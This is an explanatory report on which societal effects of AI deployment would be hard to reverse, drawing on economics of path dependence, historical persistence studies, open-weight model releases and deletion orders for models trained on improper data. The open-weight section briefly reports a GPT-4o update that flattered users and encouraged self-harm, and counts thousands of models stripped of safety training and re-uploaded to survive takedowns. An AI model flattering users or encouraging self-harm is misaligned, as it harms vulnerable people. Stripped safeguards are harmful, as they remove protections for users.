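# Which societal effects of AI deployment would be hard to reverse

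## What it means for a social change to be hard to reverse

Some of the changes that artificial intelligence (AI) is making to how people work, what companies build and which laws parliaments pass would be far easier to undo than others. An office that has used a chatbot for a few months can go back to writing its own letters the next morning, but a company that has published a model's trained parameters for anyone to copy and run cannot recall the copies. Most effects fall somewhere between these two. How hard they are to reverse depends a good deal on what people have built or forgotten since the change, and on who has come to profit from it.

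Writers on AI disagree about how much of the social change it causes will be permanent. Some expect humans to gradually and irreversibly lose influence over the economy and the state. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that two such accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, consider only the feedback that reinforces this loss. They leave out the opposition it would provoke, which could make events take different paths or reverse. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper's own historical analogies are mainly heuristic, and they make reversal plausible without showing which effects could be reversed. Answering that question requires examining each effect separately, using some terms that economists and political scientists developed long before current AI.

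### The terms

Reversing a change means restoring, at least approximately, the condition that held before it, but people can disagree about how close the restoration must be. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, mentions a primary forest that farmers have cleared. A secondary forest may grow in its place and look much like the old one but have different ecological features. A walker might consider the change reversed even though a botanist would not. Compensating someone for a change does not reverse it. Severance pay, for example, gives money to a translator who loses a job to software but does not restore the job.

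How hard a social change is to reverse depends on how much people must spend, relearn, rebuild or agree on to undo it. For example, a hospital that wanted to stop reading X-rays by machine would have to pay the salaries of extra radiologists and allow for the years it takes to train them.

A sunk cost is money already spent that stopping cannot recover, such as the price of a specialised machine that no one will buy second-hand. It is not part of the reversal cost, because it has already been spent, though people often confuse the two. A sunk cost can still hold a state in place. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) explains that a firm will keep an inferior technology as long as running the old equipment costs less than buying and running the new. If the old machine costs $6 per unit to run, and the new one costs $7 per unit ($4 to run and $3 to buy), the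 firm is right to keep the old machine, even though it would choose the new one if it were starting from nothing.

An effect shows hysteresis when it persists after its cause is gone. In 2001, Brazil imposed a nine-month policy to make millions of households use less electricity. They cut their use sharply, and about half of that cut lasted for at least twelve years after the policy ended, according to an estimate in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*. The term applies whether the lasting effect is good or bad, and the Brazilian government presumably welcomed this one.

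Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Many authors use the phrase for anything in which history matters, which the political scientist Page (2006) tried to correct in *Path Dependence*. The standard illustration had been an urn that does not meet the stricter definition. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. After the draws maroon, maroon, brown, the urn holds three maroon balls and two brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is 3/5. After brown, maroon, maroon, it holds the same balls and the chance is the same. The chance depends on which colours were drawn but not on their order, and Page calls this weaker property "phat" dependence, rearranging the letters of "path".

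American health insurance is a better example of path dependence. According to Page, who draws on work by Jacob Hacker, Roosevelt's New Deal produced public pensions but no national health scheme. Wage controls during the Second World War then stopped firms from competing for workers with higher pay but still allowed benefits, so employers began to offer health insurance. Workers came to expect it, and the medical system developed to cater to firms. If a national scheme had existed before the wage controls, employers would have had much less to offer, and later history would probably have been different. Page uses the case to argue that path dependence can arise from constraints that rule out the alternatives. It is commonly believed to require increasing returns, where a choice becomes more rewarding as more people make it.

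The order of early events can affect what happens for a while without changing the long-run outcome. In Page's example of the settlement of the American West, the order in which farmers, trappers and gold-seekers arrived determined which regions filled up first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike. Evidence that an early event changed the next decade is therefore not enough to show that it changed the long run.

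Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is too burdensome, blocked or impossible, even when many would prefer to leave. The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, describes a system that has entered a "trapping region" and cannot get out without an outside force or shock. Such shocks do sometimes end lock-in. Microwave transmission, new in the 1950s, undermined the regulations under which American telephony had stabilized, which eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. The definition has to include blocked exits because, as Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out, a definition limited to states that nobody could leave would miss cases in which people with power could change course but will not.

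### Four reasons why a change persists

From a distance, changes that last look alike. Up close there are four reasons for lasting, and they call for different responses.

A social change can be hard to reverse for any of four reasons. First, people may not want to reverse it. Most office buildings have not brought back lift operators because hardly anyone misses them. Second, reversal may be too expensive, as it often is to dredge mercury-contaminated mud from a lake bed. Third, the people who must agree to reversal may not do so. Sometimes one party benefits from the change and can veto its reversal, and sometimes everyone would switch back if everyone else did, but each waits for the rest. Finally, reversal may be impossible, as when a species has gone extinct or strangers have read a secret.

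Only the last three are resistance to reversal. When a change lasts because people like it, its reversibility hasn't been tested, and it may be easy to undo once they stop liking it.

The popularity of a change is a poor guide to how hard it would be to reverse. A change that nobody wants to undo at first can become too hard to undo without any newsworthy event, as the people who knew how to run the old system retire and its buildings are put to other uses. Tastes can shift too, since people who grew up after the change have nothing to compare it with.

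### When going back pays

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that going back would bring a gain of *g* every year from then on, and that people discount future money at a rate *r* per year. The whole stream is then worth

g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + g/(1 + r)³ + … = g/r

at the moment of return. Against it stands the reversal cost, which people pay once. Call it K(t), where *t* is the number of years the new arrangement has been in use. Return pays while

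g/r > K(t).

Suppose a public agency regrets adopting a system and would gain $2 million a year by dropping it. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 2/0.05 = $40 million, however long the agency has used the system. Reversal would cost $10 million at the outset, plus $3 million for each year of use, as staff leave, records change format and other offices adapt. After five years, reversal would cost $25 million, leaving a net gain of $15 million. After ten years, it would cost $40 million and the net gain would be zero. After fifteen years, the agency would have to spend $55 million to gain $40 million, so it would keep the system even though the system is no better than before and no one has defended it.

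The deadline depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10%, the gain is worth 20 million and going back stops being worthwhile after three years and four months. At 2.5%, the gain is worth 80 million and the agency has more than 23 years to go back. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still differ by two decades on when it becomes too late. Delay also costs money well before the deadline. The surplus from going back is 18 million in year four and 15 million in year five. Those 15 million are worth about 14.3 million in year four, so waiting a year costs the agency about 3.7 million.

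All of this assumes that K rises without limit. Some reversal costs level off, and if this one stopped at 30 million, reversal would be worthwhile in any year. Others fall because someone invents a cheaper method of reversal. The yearly gain from reversal may also grow if the harm does. In the twentieth year, with a reversal cost of 70 million, a gain of more than 3.5 million a year would make reversal worth considering again. Each case therefore requires finding out whether K grows, and how fast.

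The result also depends on whose gain and whose cost go into the formula. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an annotated reading list, gives much the same comparison for users who might adopt a new technology. Unless the discounted gain exceeds the switching cost (what a user loses or pays when changing from one product or way of working to another), staying put is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by moving alone. A hundred firms might all do better by going back together even though each would lose by going back alone. In that case g/r exceeds K for the group but not for any single firm. The firms would have to agree to go back together, so the reversal cost has to include the cost of reaching that agreement.

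### Regret and remediable error

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that the literature on path dependence had been careless about whether a persistent bad state shows that somebody made a mistake, and they distinguished three degrees of path dependence. They illustrated these with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta, which VHS won.

Path dependence is first-degree if VHS and Beta were equally good, so that VHS won by chance and its win lasted, but nobody was worse off. It is second-degree if Beta later proved better in ways that no buyer could have known when VHS took over the market. The outcome is then regrettable and costly to change, but it is not an error given what people knew. It is third-degree if a better option was available, someone knew or could have known that its benefits exceeded its costs, and the market still did not adopt it. For example, buyers might have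 preferred Beta at the time without knowing that others did too, or everyone today might know that switching is worth the cost and still not switch.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, because it is the only kind with a feasible improvement, "now or at some time in the past". First-degree path dependence leaves nothing to correct. In second-degree path dependence, no one could have chosen better beforehand, and the cost of changing may now exceed the gain.

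In the example of the agency with the regretted system, the classification depends on when the staff learned of the defect and whether going back was still worthwhile then. Suppose it is now year twelve, and going back would cost 46 million for a gain worth 40 million. If the defect came to light only this year, the case is second-degree, because the outcome was bad luck and is no longer worth undoing. If the staff knew of the defect in year five, when going back would have left a surplus of 15 million, the case is third-degree, even though going back is no longer worthwhile.

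Liebowitz and Margolis believe that third-degree cases are rare, because such a case requires someone to know the better course and yet fail to profit from organising the move to it. They apply this objection to Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies. In their account, video recorders were not a third-degree case either. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines with four hours of recording time in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Beta. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football matches, so Beta's large early lead did not lock them in.

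David, whose account of the typewriter keyboard had done much to start the argument, objected that the three degrees classify outcomes by efficiency and reveal little about the process that produced them. He also thought that the third degree, as defined, would include almost no cases. If a surplus would remain after paying every cost of escape, including the cost of negotiating it, rational people would already have left. Calling only such cases "serious" disregards the costs of escape, which a better decision at the start may have avoided. He added that critics who find no private remedy tend to forget that a state can sometimes coordinate a move that no group of buyers could, though it may cost more than it is worth.

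On reversal, David has the stronger argument. The classification works well for assigning blame, and Liebowitz and Margolis are right that persistence alone doesn't prove failure. But a society can be stuck with a second-degree outcome, which nobody could have known to avoid, for just as long as with a third-degree one. David also observes that people usually patch a bad state. The repairs to old software before the year 2000 counted as productive investment at the time, but part of that spending was a deferred cost of earlier choices about how to store dates. Patching makes a bad state more bearable, which weakens the case for leaving it.

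### Why irreversibility gives waiting a value

There is an argument for delaying steps that cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made it about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997) restates it in a two-period form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In this version, development is irreversible, and its future benefits are uncertain until the second period begins.

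The same logic applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. Suppose a published model is equally likely to be worth $100 million or −$60 million to society in the second period, and an unpublished model is worth nothing. Publication is worth $20 million on average, so a developer who must decide once and for all should publish. A developer who can wait until the value is known will publish only in the good case, which is worth (100 + 0)/2 = $50 million on average. The $30 million difference is the option value of waiting. Publishing at once makes sense only if it brings more than $30 million in benefits during the first period.

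In general, write B₁ for the second-period benefit if the step has been taken and B₀ for the benefit if it has not. The option value is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E stands for the average over what might happen. It is never negative, since choosing after the facts are in can do no worse on average than choosing before. Nothing in the argument depends on a dislike of risk. The calculation uses plain averages throughout, and the whole of the value comes from being able to act on what one learns.

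Waiting therefore has no extra value if there is nothing to learn, or if nobody would act on what they learned. The OECD chapter makes the first point and adds that in climate policy, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and neither can the climate that people lose while they wait for better science. Delay can also let an opportunity lapse, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, so waiting preserves options only to a degree.

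It remains unclear how large the value is in practice, and two studies of it differ too much to support a rule of thumb. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which the value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that the price respondents put on giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

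Before an irreversible step, waiting has option value because information arrives while the choice stays open. After a step whose reversal cost K(t) rises over time, waiting still brings information, but the information becomes less useful because it is harder to act on. An organisation that adopts a system "to see how it goes" may not find out until reversing the decision is no longer worthwhile.

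### A scale of reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree, so this report uses a scale based on how long a determined effort to restore the old condition would take, including the time needed to get agreement. A change is fast to reverse if that takes under two years, slow if it takes two to twenty, and generational if it takes more than twenty, by which point many of those who remember the old condition will have left working life. It is permanent if there is no known means of reversal, though people may later invent one. The scale has no separate category for lock-in that might last as long as civilisation does, which concerns some writers, including Forethought. It also does not measure harm, and a permanent change may be a very good one.

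We classify an effect by asking four questions. The first is whether it fades once its cause stops. Some effects do, while others last until someone removes them, and the Brazilian electricity savings partly faded and partly lasted. The second is whether restoring the old state would take money, trained people, a new law, or something that no longer exists. The third is who must agree to the reversal, and whether any of them benefit from things as they are. The fourth is whether the effect gets harder to undo with time. An effect that would take five years to undo today, but gets harder to undo every year, can be worse than one that will always take ten years.

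## How long the effects of past institutions and shocks have lasted

Some past institutions and disasters left almost no trace after twenty years, while others seem to affect where people live and how much they earn centuries later. Economists' studies of both kinds are the closest thing we have to a test of hysteresis on whole societies. Comparing these cases requires knowing what the original cause was, whether it had ended, how fast its effect decayed and what carried the effect forward. A carrier is anything that keeps an effect going after its cause has gone, such as a building, a habit that parents pass on to children, or the fact that everyone else still lives in the same town.

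### Half-life

The half-life of an effect is the time it takes for half of it to disappear. If the half-life is *h* years, the share that remains after *t* years is

(1/2)^(t/h).

An effect with a half-life of 20 years keeps 25% of its original size after 40 years and about 3% after 100. With a half-life of 100 years, it keeps about 76% after 40 years and 50% after 100.

Two measurements at different dates are enough to estimate a half-life. If an effect shrinks from E₀ to E₁ in *t* years, then

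h = t × ln 2 / ln(E₀/E₁).

A gap between two regions that falls from 12 points to 9 in ten years has a half-life of about 24 years. This calculation assumes that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every year, and many social effects do not. The Brazilian electricity savings, for example, have no single half-life because only part of them faded.

### Towns and cities

The Allied bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War is a good test because the shock was enormous and ended on a known date. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein traced Japan's regional population from the Stone Age to the modern era and treated the bombing as a shock to the relative sizes of its cities. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, the cities took only about two decades to return to their prewar growth trends.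 If a return to trend means recovering nine-tenths of the loss, the half-life of the effect was about six years. Hiroshima's layout recovered faster. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found from newly digitized records that this took less than five years after the atomic bomb, which implies a half-life of about eighteen months on the same assumption.

Davis and Weinstein explain the recovery mainly by lasting features of each place, such as a harbour or flat land, that bombing does not remove. They argue that increasing returns affect how unevenly people spread out, but not which regions are crowded. Takeda and Yamagishi give more weight to people and firms wanting to be near one another. Their model reproduces Hiroshima's recovery, but it has a second equilibrium in which the centre never recovers. On this view, people rebuilt the centre partly because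 they expected others to, and a different expectation could have kept them away. The German evidence also suggests that recovery is not automatic. Broadstreet describes a study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm in which bombed West German cities recovered much as the Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not.

The effect of the bombing faded because the older pattern of settlement lasted, so the case can be an example of either fading or persistence, depending on which change is being considered.

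In the United States, by contrast, the effect of a temporary advantage has not shrunk. The fall line in the south-east marks the last rapids on many rivers before they reach the sea. Boats had to stop there, people carried the goods around the falls, and some of the falls powered early factories. Towns grew at these portage sites. Both advantages became obsolete long ago. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, compared the sites with other places in the same river basins. The land changes only gradually from coastal plain to upland, so the comparison places share most features of the portage sites except the falls. The portage sites remain more important than their surroundings today, and an earlier version of the paper, *Portage*, describes their importance as "even increasing", so the effect cannot be described by a half-life.

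Bleakley and Lin consider two explanations for this, sunk costs and increasing returns. If only the sunk costs of old mills and houses kept people at the falls, the attraction would weaken as the buildings wore out. With increasing returns, people come because other people and firms are already there, so each generation gives the next a reason to come. Increasing returns fit better with an advantage that has outlasted the first buildings, and they are the basis of the model in the earlier version of the paper.

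Roman towns in France lasted even longer, and their locations did more harm. The collapse of the Western Roman Empire ended town life in Britain for a time but not in France. Michaels and Rauch (2018) used this difference in *Resetting the Urban Network* to study whether history can trap towns in bad places. When towns revived in the Middle Ages, the British built many of theirs on new sites with better access to navigable water, while the French more often stayed where the Romans had been. A summary of the study, quoted in the blog post *stickiness of cities* (2017), gives the figures. Sixteen of the twenty largest French cities are on or near a Roman town, compared with two of the twenty largest in Britain. In 1700, when sea trade mattered a great deal, 87% of British town-dwellers lived in towns with access to the sea, but only 56% of the French did.

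By then, the Roman administration that was the original cause had been gone for more than a thousand years, but the towns remained. A French merchant who moved alone to an empty stretch of coast would have found no customers there, even if everyone would have done better by moving together. *Persistence* (Voth 2020), a survey of research on long-lasting effects, describes the French towns as locked in because nobody ever paid the one-off cost of moving. Instead, both countries spent huge sums on canals, which reduced the disadvantages of badly placed towns. An earlier version of the study, *Resetting the urban network*, reports that towns without coastal access still grew more slowly in both countries between 1200 and 1800. Britain avoided much of this loss only because its towns had collapsed.

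Voth mentions both the Japanese and American results without resolving their apparent contradiction. They are compatible because the two shocks had different effects on people's reasons for living somewhere. The bombing destroyed buildings in places where people still had reasons to settle, and it ended before those who remembered the old city had died or moved elsewhere for good. The falls brought people together for long enough that having others nearby became a reason to stay.

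### Attitudes

Attitudes can outlast the government that encouraged them. East Germans lived under a Communist regime with extensive redistribution until 1990. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared East and West Germans' answers to surveys from 1997 and 2002, which asked whether the state or private forces should provide for groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the economists controlled for people's economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under the regime longest. The gap was already closing, but the economists calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

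When the German panel survey repeated the question in 2017, convergence had slowed sharply. On care for the sick, East Germans were still 9.8 percentage points more likely to favour the state, down from 11.3 points in 2002. At that rate, the gap would take about 73 years to halve. The published ranges for 1997 to 2002 imply a half-life of only about 8 to 13 years, so extrapolating from that period would have predicted a much smaller gap in 2017.

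Extending the later rate is also risky. If the gap on care for the sick follows a straight line through the 2002 and 2017 figures, it would close in a further 98 years. If it instead halves every 73 years, about 3.9 points would remain at that date. For support for the unemployed, the straight line reaches zero in 2025.

Convergence slowed because, between 2002 and 2017, it came mostly from younger people replacing older ones. Individual East and West Germans who answered every survey in that period did not, on average, move closer together by a statistically significant amount. Generational replacement may not close the gap completely either. Germans born in the 1990s to at least one East German parent also leaned towards the state on all five questions, although only one of the differences was significant at the 5% level. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference by itself.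 This suggests that parents pass on the effect more than schools or neighbours do.

It is less clear that the cause had ended, or that Communism was the only cause. Unemployment stayed higher in the East after the regime fell, and allowing for regional unemployment shrinks the estimated East–West difference by roughly a quarter to a third. That part of the difference may fade only when the regional economies converge. Voth also cites research by Becker, Mergele and Woessmann showing that, before 1945, the area that became East Germany already had fewer churchgoers, more working women and more Communist voters than the West. The larger gap among people who spent longer under the regime is evidence that Communism did change attitudes, but some of the difference probably predates it. The gap later narrowed partly because West Germans became more favourable to state provision between 1997 and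 2017, not only because East Germans moved towards earlier West German views.

Other attitudes have disappeared from the data and then come back. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* describes research on Greek districts where the German army massacred civilians in the Second World War. Before the Greek debt crisis, people there bought German cars much as other Greeks did. During the crisis, when many Greeks blamed Germany for austerity, sales fell more in those districts than elsewhere. Austrian towns that Ottoman armies pillaged in 1529 and 1683 did not vote further to the right than other towns in the twentieth century. They began to do so after the far-right Freedom Party campaigned against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005. Voth points out that street names and coats of arms in such towns still commemorate the sieges.

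In both places, the effect persisted as a memory that nobody had a reason to act on until a politician or a crisis gave them one. A researcher who studied either place in the intervening years would have measured no effect and wrongly concluded that it had disappeared.

### Forced labour in Peru

The best-known study of a lasting institution, *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010), examines the *mita*, a system of forced labour under Spanish rule in the Andes. From 1573 to 1812, districts inside a fixed boundary had to send a seventh of their working-age men to two mining areas each year. The study compares districts on either side of the old boundary, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Places just inside and just outside a boundary usually have much the same climate and soil, so if living standards change abruptly there, the likely cause is whatever applied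 on only one side.

Dell found that household consumption today is about 25% lower inside the boundary and that the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher. The labour draft had ended about two centuries earlier, and Dell used Spanish and Peruvian records to trace why its effects lasted. Districts inside the boundary had fewer large landowners and less schooling, and they are still less well connected to the road network. Dell argues that having fewer large landowners made these districts poorer because landowners elsewhere had the influence to get roads built, which also benefited their neighbours. Other economists have since proposed migration as another reason the effects lasted.

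The size of the gap sets a lower limit on its half-life, though there is no series of measurements from which to calculate the half-life itself. Consumption cannot be more than 100% lower on one side than on the other, and getting from 100% to 25% takes two halvings. If the gap decayed at a constant rate over nearly two hundred years, its half-life must have been almost a century or more. But the gap may instead have been small in 1812 and widened later, as one side got roads and the other did not. In that case, ending the labour draft removed the first cause without stopping the process it had started.

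### The dispute over spatial data

All of this assumes that the gap at the boundary exists and that the mita caused it. The economist Morgan Kelly has argued for several years that studies of this type make chance patterns look like effects of history.

The problem arises when comparing places because neighbouring places resemble each other and many things vary gradually across a country. In Italy, for example, many variables differ between north and south, so two of them can be closely correlated even if neither affects the other. Standard tests also treat each town as separate evidence, although data from one town may add little to data from its neighbours.

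Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used simulated data to show that similarity between neighbouring places can make unrelated variables look related. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "Historical Variable" and a "Modern Outcome". They generated the two variables independently, but made each one similar among neighbours, as real data are. They then measured the relationship with a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as significant because chance should produce one only 5% of the time. In these simulations, chance produced one 38% of the time, and produced a value above 4 in 8% of runs. Neighbours were so similar that the 250 towns gave about as much information about an average as 12 unrelated towns would.

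Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, examined 27 published studies. In most of them, artificial spatial noise commonly fit the modern data better than the historical variable did. A year later, in *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

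Conley and Kelly retested one leading result from each of 30 studies in major journals. Adding simple controls for location made about a third of the results insignificant at the 5% level. Their full method fits a flexible surface to remove broad geographical trends, then divides the places into a few large regions, usually four, and estimates uncertainty from the differences between regions. With this method, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level, and two or three more at the 10% level. One of the two links the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition in a place to its income today, and the other links folk tales in which tricksters get punished to present-day trust.

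The mita study was among those that did not pass. Its original p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance if the mita had no effect, was 0.001. It rose to 0.32 with simple controls for location and was 0.19 with the full method. In a check that varied the number of regions, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.19.

The mita could still have had a lasting effect despite those figures. With only four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to count as significant, so the method can easily miss a real effect of moderate size. Conley and Kelly accept that their confidence intervals may be wider than necessary. They insist that they are not disproving any particular study, and write of history's legacies that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". That seems right about Peru, where a result that looked almost certain is now suggestive evidence, supported by Dell's archival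 work on land and schooling.

Conley and Kelly tested only one of this section's five main studies, Dell's. The studies by Bleakley and Lin and by Michaels and Rauch also compare places, so the same worry could apply to them. It matters less for the finding that Japanese cities recovered, because the usual error is to find a lasting effect where there is none.

Voth, replying to Kelly's work, concluded that "persistence is real", while conceding that researchers often attribute effects to the wrong cause or try many specifications until one looks significant. His best evidence comes from studies of families rather than from maps. Studies in Germany find that adults resemble their parents in how much they trust others and how willing they are to take risks. Studies of immigrants' children find that the number of children they have is related to birth rates in the country their parents left.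 Because these families moved, the old country's geography cannot be affecting them directly. A separate critical review, *Persistence* (2023), repeated and extended the analysis of seven papers and found "moderate evidence" of long-term effects that pass through parents.

However, parents' attitudes explain only about 7% to 11% of the variation in their children's attitudes, a correlation of roughly 0.3. If each generation passed on only that much, the correlation would be below 0.03 after three generations. Voth answers that transmission over several generations can be stronger than the parent-child link implies, and observes that grandchildren resemble their grandparents in income and status more than this kind of calculation predicts. Even so, an attitude that lasts for centuries probably needs support from outside the family, such as a school, a church or a continuing economic advantage.

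Some critics object to how this research uses history rather than to its statistics. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* re-examines two papers that trace support for the Nazis to older culture and social ties, and it attributes their conclusions partly to misused historical sources. *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, written by the researchers it criticizes, disputes this. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, credit research on persistence with bringing history back into social science but think some of it has overcorrected for the earlier neglect.

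### The effects that nobody studies

Even if every published result were correct, together they would exaggerate how long effects last, because researchers choose to study effects that lasted. *Persistence studies*, a survey of ten leading economics journals, covers articles that explain an outcome by permanent features of a place or by events at least a hundred years earlier. Almost all of them examine present-day outcomes. An institution whose effects disappeared after forty years would leave no such outcome to explain, so it is unlikely to appear in these articles.

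Suppose 1,000 comparable events took place two hundred years ago. The effects of 950 had a half-life of 20 years, and the effects of the other 50 had a half-life of 200 years. Today, about a thousandth of the original effect remains for the 950, and half remains for the 50. A researcher who looks for events with visible effects today will find only the 50, and may conclude that the effects of such events typically last for centuries, although for 95% of them they did not.

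Unreliable tests make this worse. When Conley and Kelly replaced the historical variable in the original regressions with artificial noise, the noise had a "significant" effect 27% of the time in the median study. At that rate, about 257 of the 950 faded events would also appear to have lasting effects. The researcher would have 307 apparent legacies, of which about five in six would be false.

The remedy is to choose the event first and then follow every place it affected, whatever happened to it later. Davis and Weinstein did this with the bombing of Japan and found that most of the effect had disappeared. Comparing whole sets of countries also helps. Voth reports that income per person in 1500 explains about 20% of the differences in income between countries in 1998. That is a large share after five centuries, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The sugar islands of the Caribbean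 were once among the richest places in the world and have since fallen far behind, while South Korea went from poverty to wealth within two generations.

### Carriers to look for in AI

History therefore provides no general figure for how long social changes last that could be applied to AI. The estimates range from a half-life of about eighteen months for the layout of Hiroshima to no measurable decay at the American portage sites, and nobody has counted the events that had no lasting effect. An average of these estimates would depend mostly on which cases economists chose to study.

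The carriers are more useful because people can look for them while a technology is still new. If AI companies gather in a city because electricity is cheap there, their staff and suppliers may keep them there after the price rises, as happened with the towns at the falls. Shared technical standards, such as keyboard layouts and railway gauges, can similarly keep people using the same system, even when they are in different places.

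Missing institutions are easier to overlook. Suppose a district relies on a chatbot for legal advice and never opens an advice centre. If the chatbot is later withdrawn, the district will have neither the centre nor the local lawyers who might have campaigned for one. In Peru, too, Dell found a lack of roads and schooling, among other things. Families can also pass on a reliance on AI, if parents who ask a chatbot about every illness bring up children who do the same. People whom an automated system wrongly accused of benefit fraud may show no unusual distrust of the state for years, until a new scandal or a politician reminds them.

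The Japanese cities suggest that a return to the old arrangement is likely when people still have reasons to go back and expect others to do the same. A school that gives up an AI tutor after a year still has classrooms, a timetable and teachers who expect to teach, so it could probably recover quickly. If the teachers had left and the building had become flats, the change would be harder to reverse, and the school would be more like the French towns far from the sea.

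Measurements made soon after AI is withdrawn may be a poor guide to how long full recovery will take. The gap between East and West Germans on care for the sick shrank quickly during the five years in which economists first measured it, then hardly changed for fifteen. An office that stops using AI may likewise recover its easiest habits in the first few months but take longer to recover the rest.

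## Released models, disclosed information and emissions that cannot be taken back

Nobody can take back a file that strangers have copied or a gas that has mixed into the air, because there is no one place to collect it from, whereas people could rebuild Hiroshima because the site was still there. Most effects become harder to reverse over years, but this kind can become irreversible within days.

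### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can copy and run it. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users only send it requests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the closed models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. That August, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have reversed this release. At the time of their paper, users were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

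A release begins when the developer uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Other people then upload copies, often compressed to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models stripped of their safety training. It found that others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so the models stayed available even if a host removed the original.

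Users also train downloaded models further or merge them with others, then publish the results under new names. Public sites now host millions of models, many descended from a fairly small number of original releases, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developers' safety tests covered only the originals, and the descendants differ more from them with each generation.

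Some copies of a released model are on private disks, where nobody can count them. Developers can embed a hidden signal in a model to help trace models derived from it, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such signals as harder to maintain in open-weight models than in closed ones.

Even a very successful recall would probably fail. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each of them, independently, has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is

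0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. One surviving copy is enough, because it is as good as the original and its owner can upload it again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes hosting sites' removal of a released model as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy. A takedown therefore reduces how many people use the model but doesn't restore the situation before its release.

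### What fades after a release

A published model will work as well in ten years as it did on the first day, and better software may improve its results. But its value relative to other models falls, and few people choose a 2023 model for programming in late 2026. A model that can find a certain flaw in web servers also becomes less useful to attackers as server owners fix that flaw.

How much one release matters also depends on what would have happened without it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If another developer would have published an equally capable model nine months later, the first release made that capability public nine months earlier. The difference it made then largely ends when the second model appears, although the capability stays public permanently.

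An old model that is already good enough to do damage can still do it after better models are released. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Better models do not help the victims, and software updates cannot protect a person's likeness.

Since no later fix will reach every copy of a published model, the useful precautions come before publication. A developer can keep the option of not publishing while a limited group tries the model and the developer watches what they do with it. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which such filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but also one attempt, on gpt-oss, that did not work.

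### Personal data inside models

People can change a stolen password but not their face or date of birth. If a company trains a model on such data, deleting the data afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began ordering companies to destroy the models too.

The FTC's first order to delete tools built from improperly collected data concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how the FTC later used similar wording against other companies, including Everalbum, which had trained a face recognition system on pictures from users of its photo app. The final settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the models it had built from users'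 uploads. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, counted five such cases by 2023, including one against Amazon's Ring cameras. The FTC again sought to dismantle tools built from improperly collected data in 2024, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2024).

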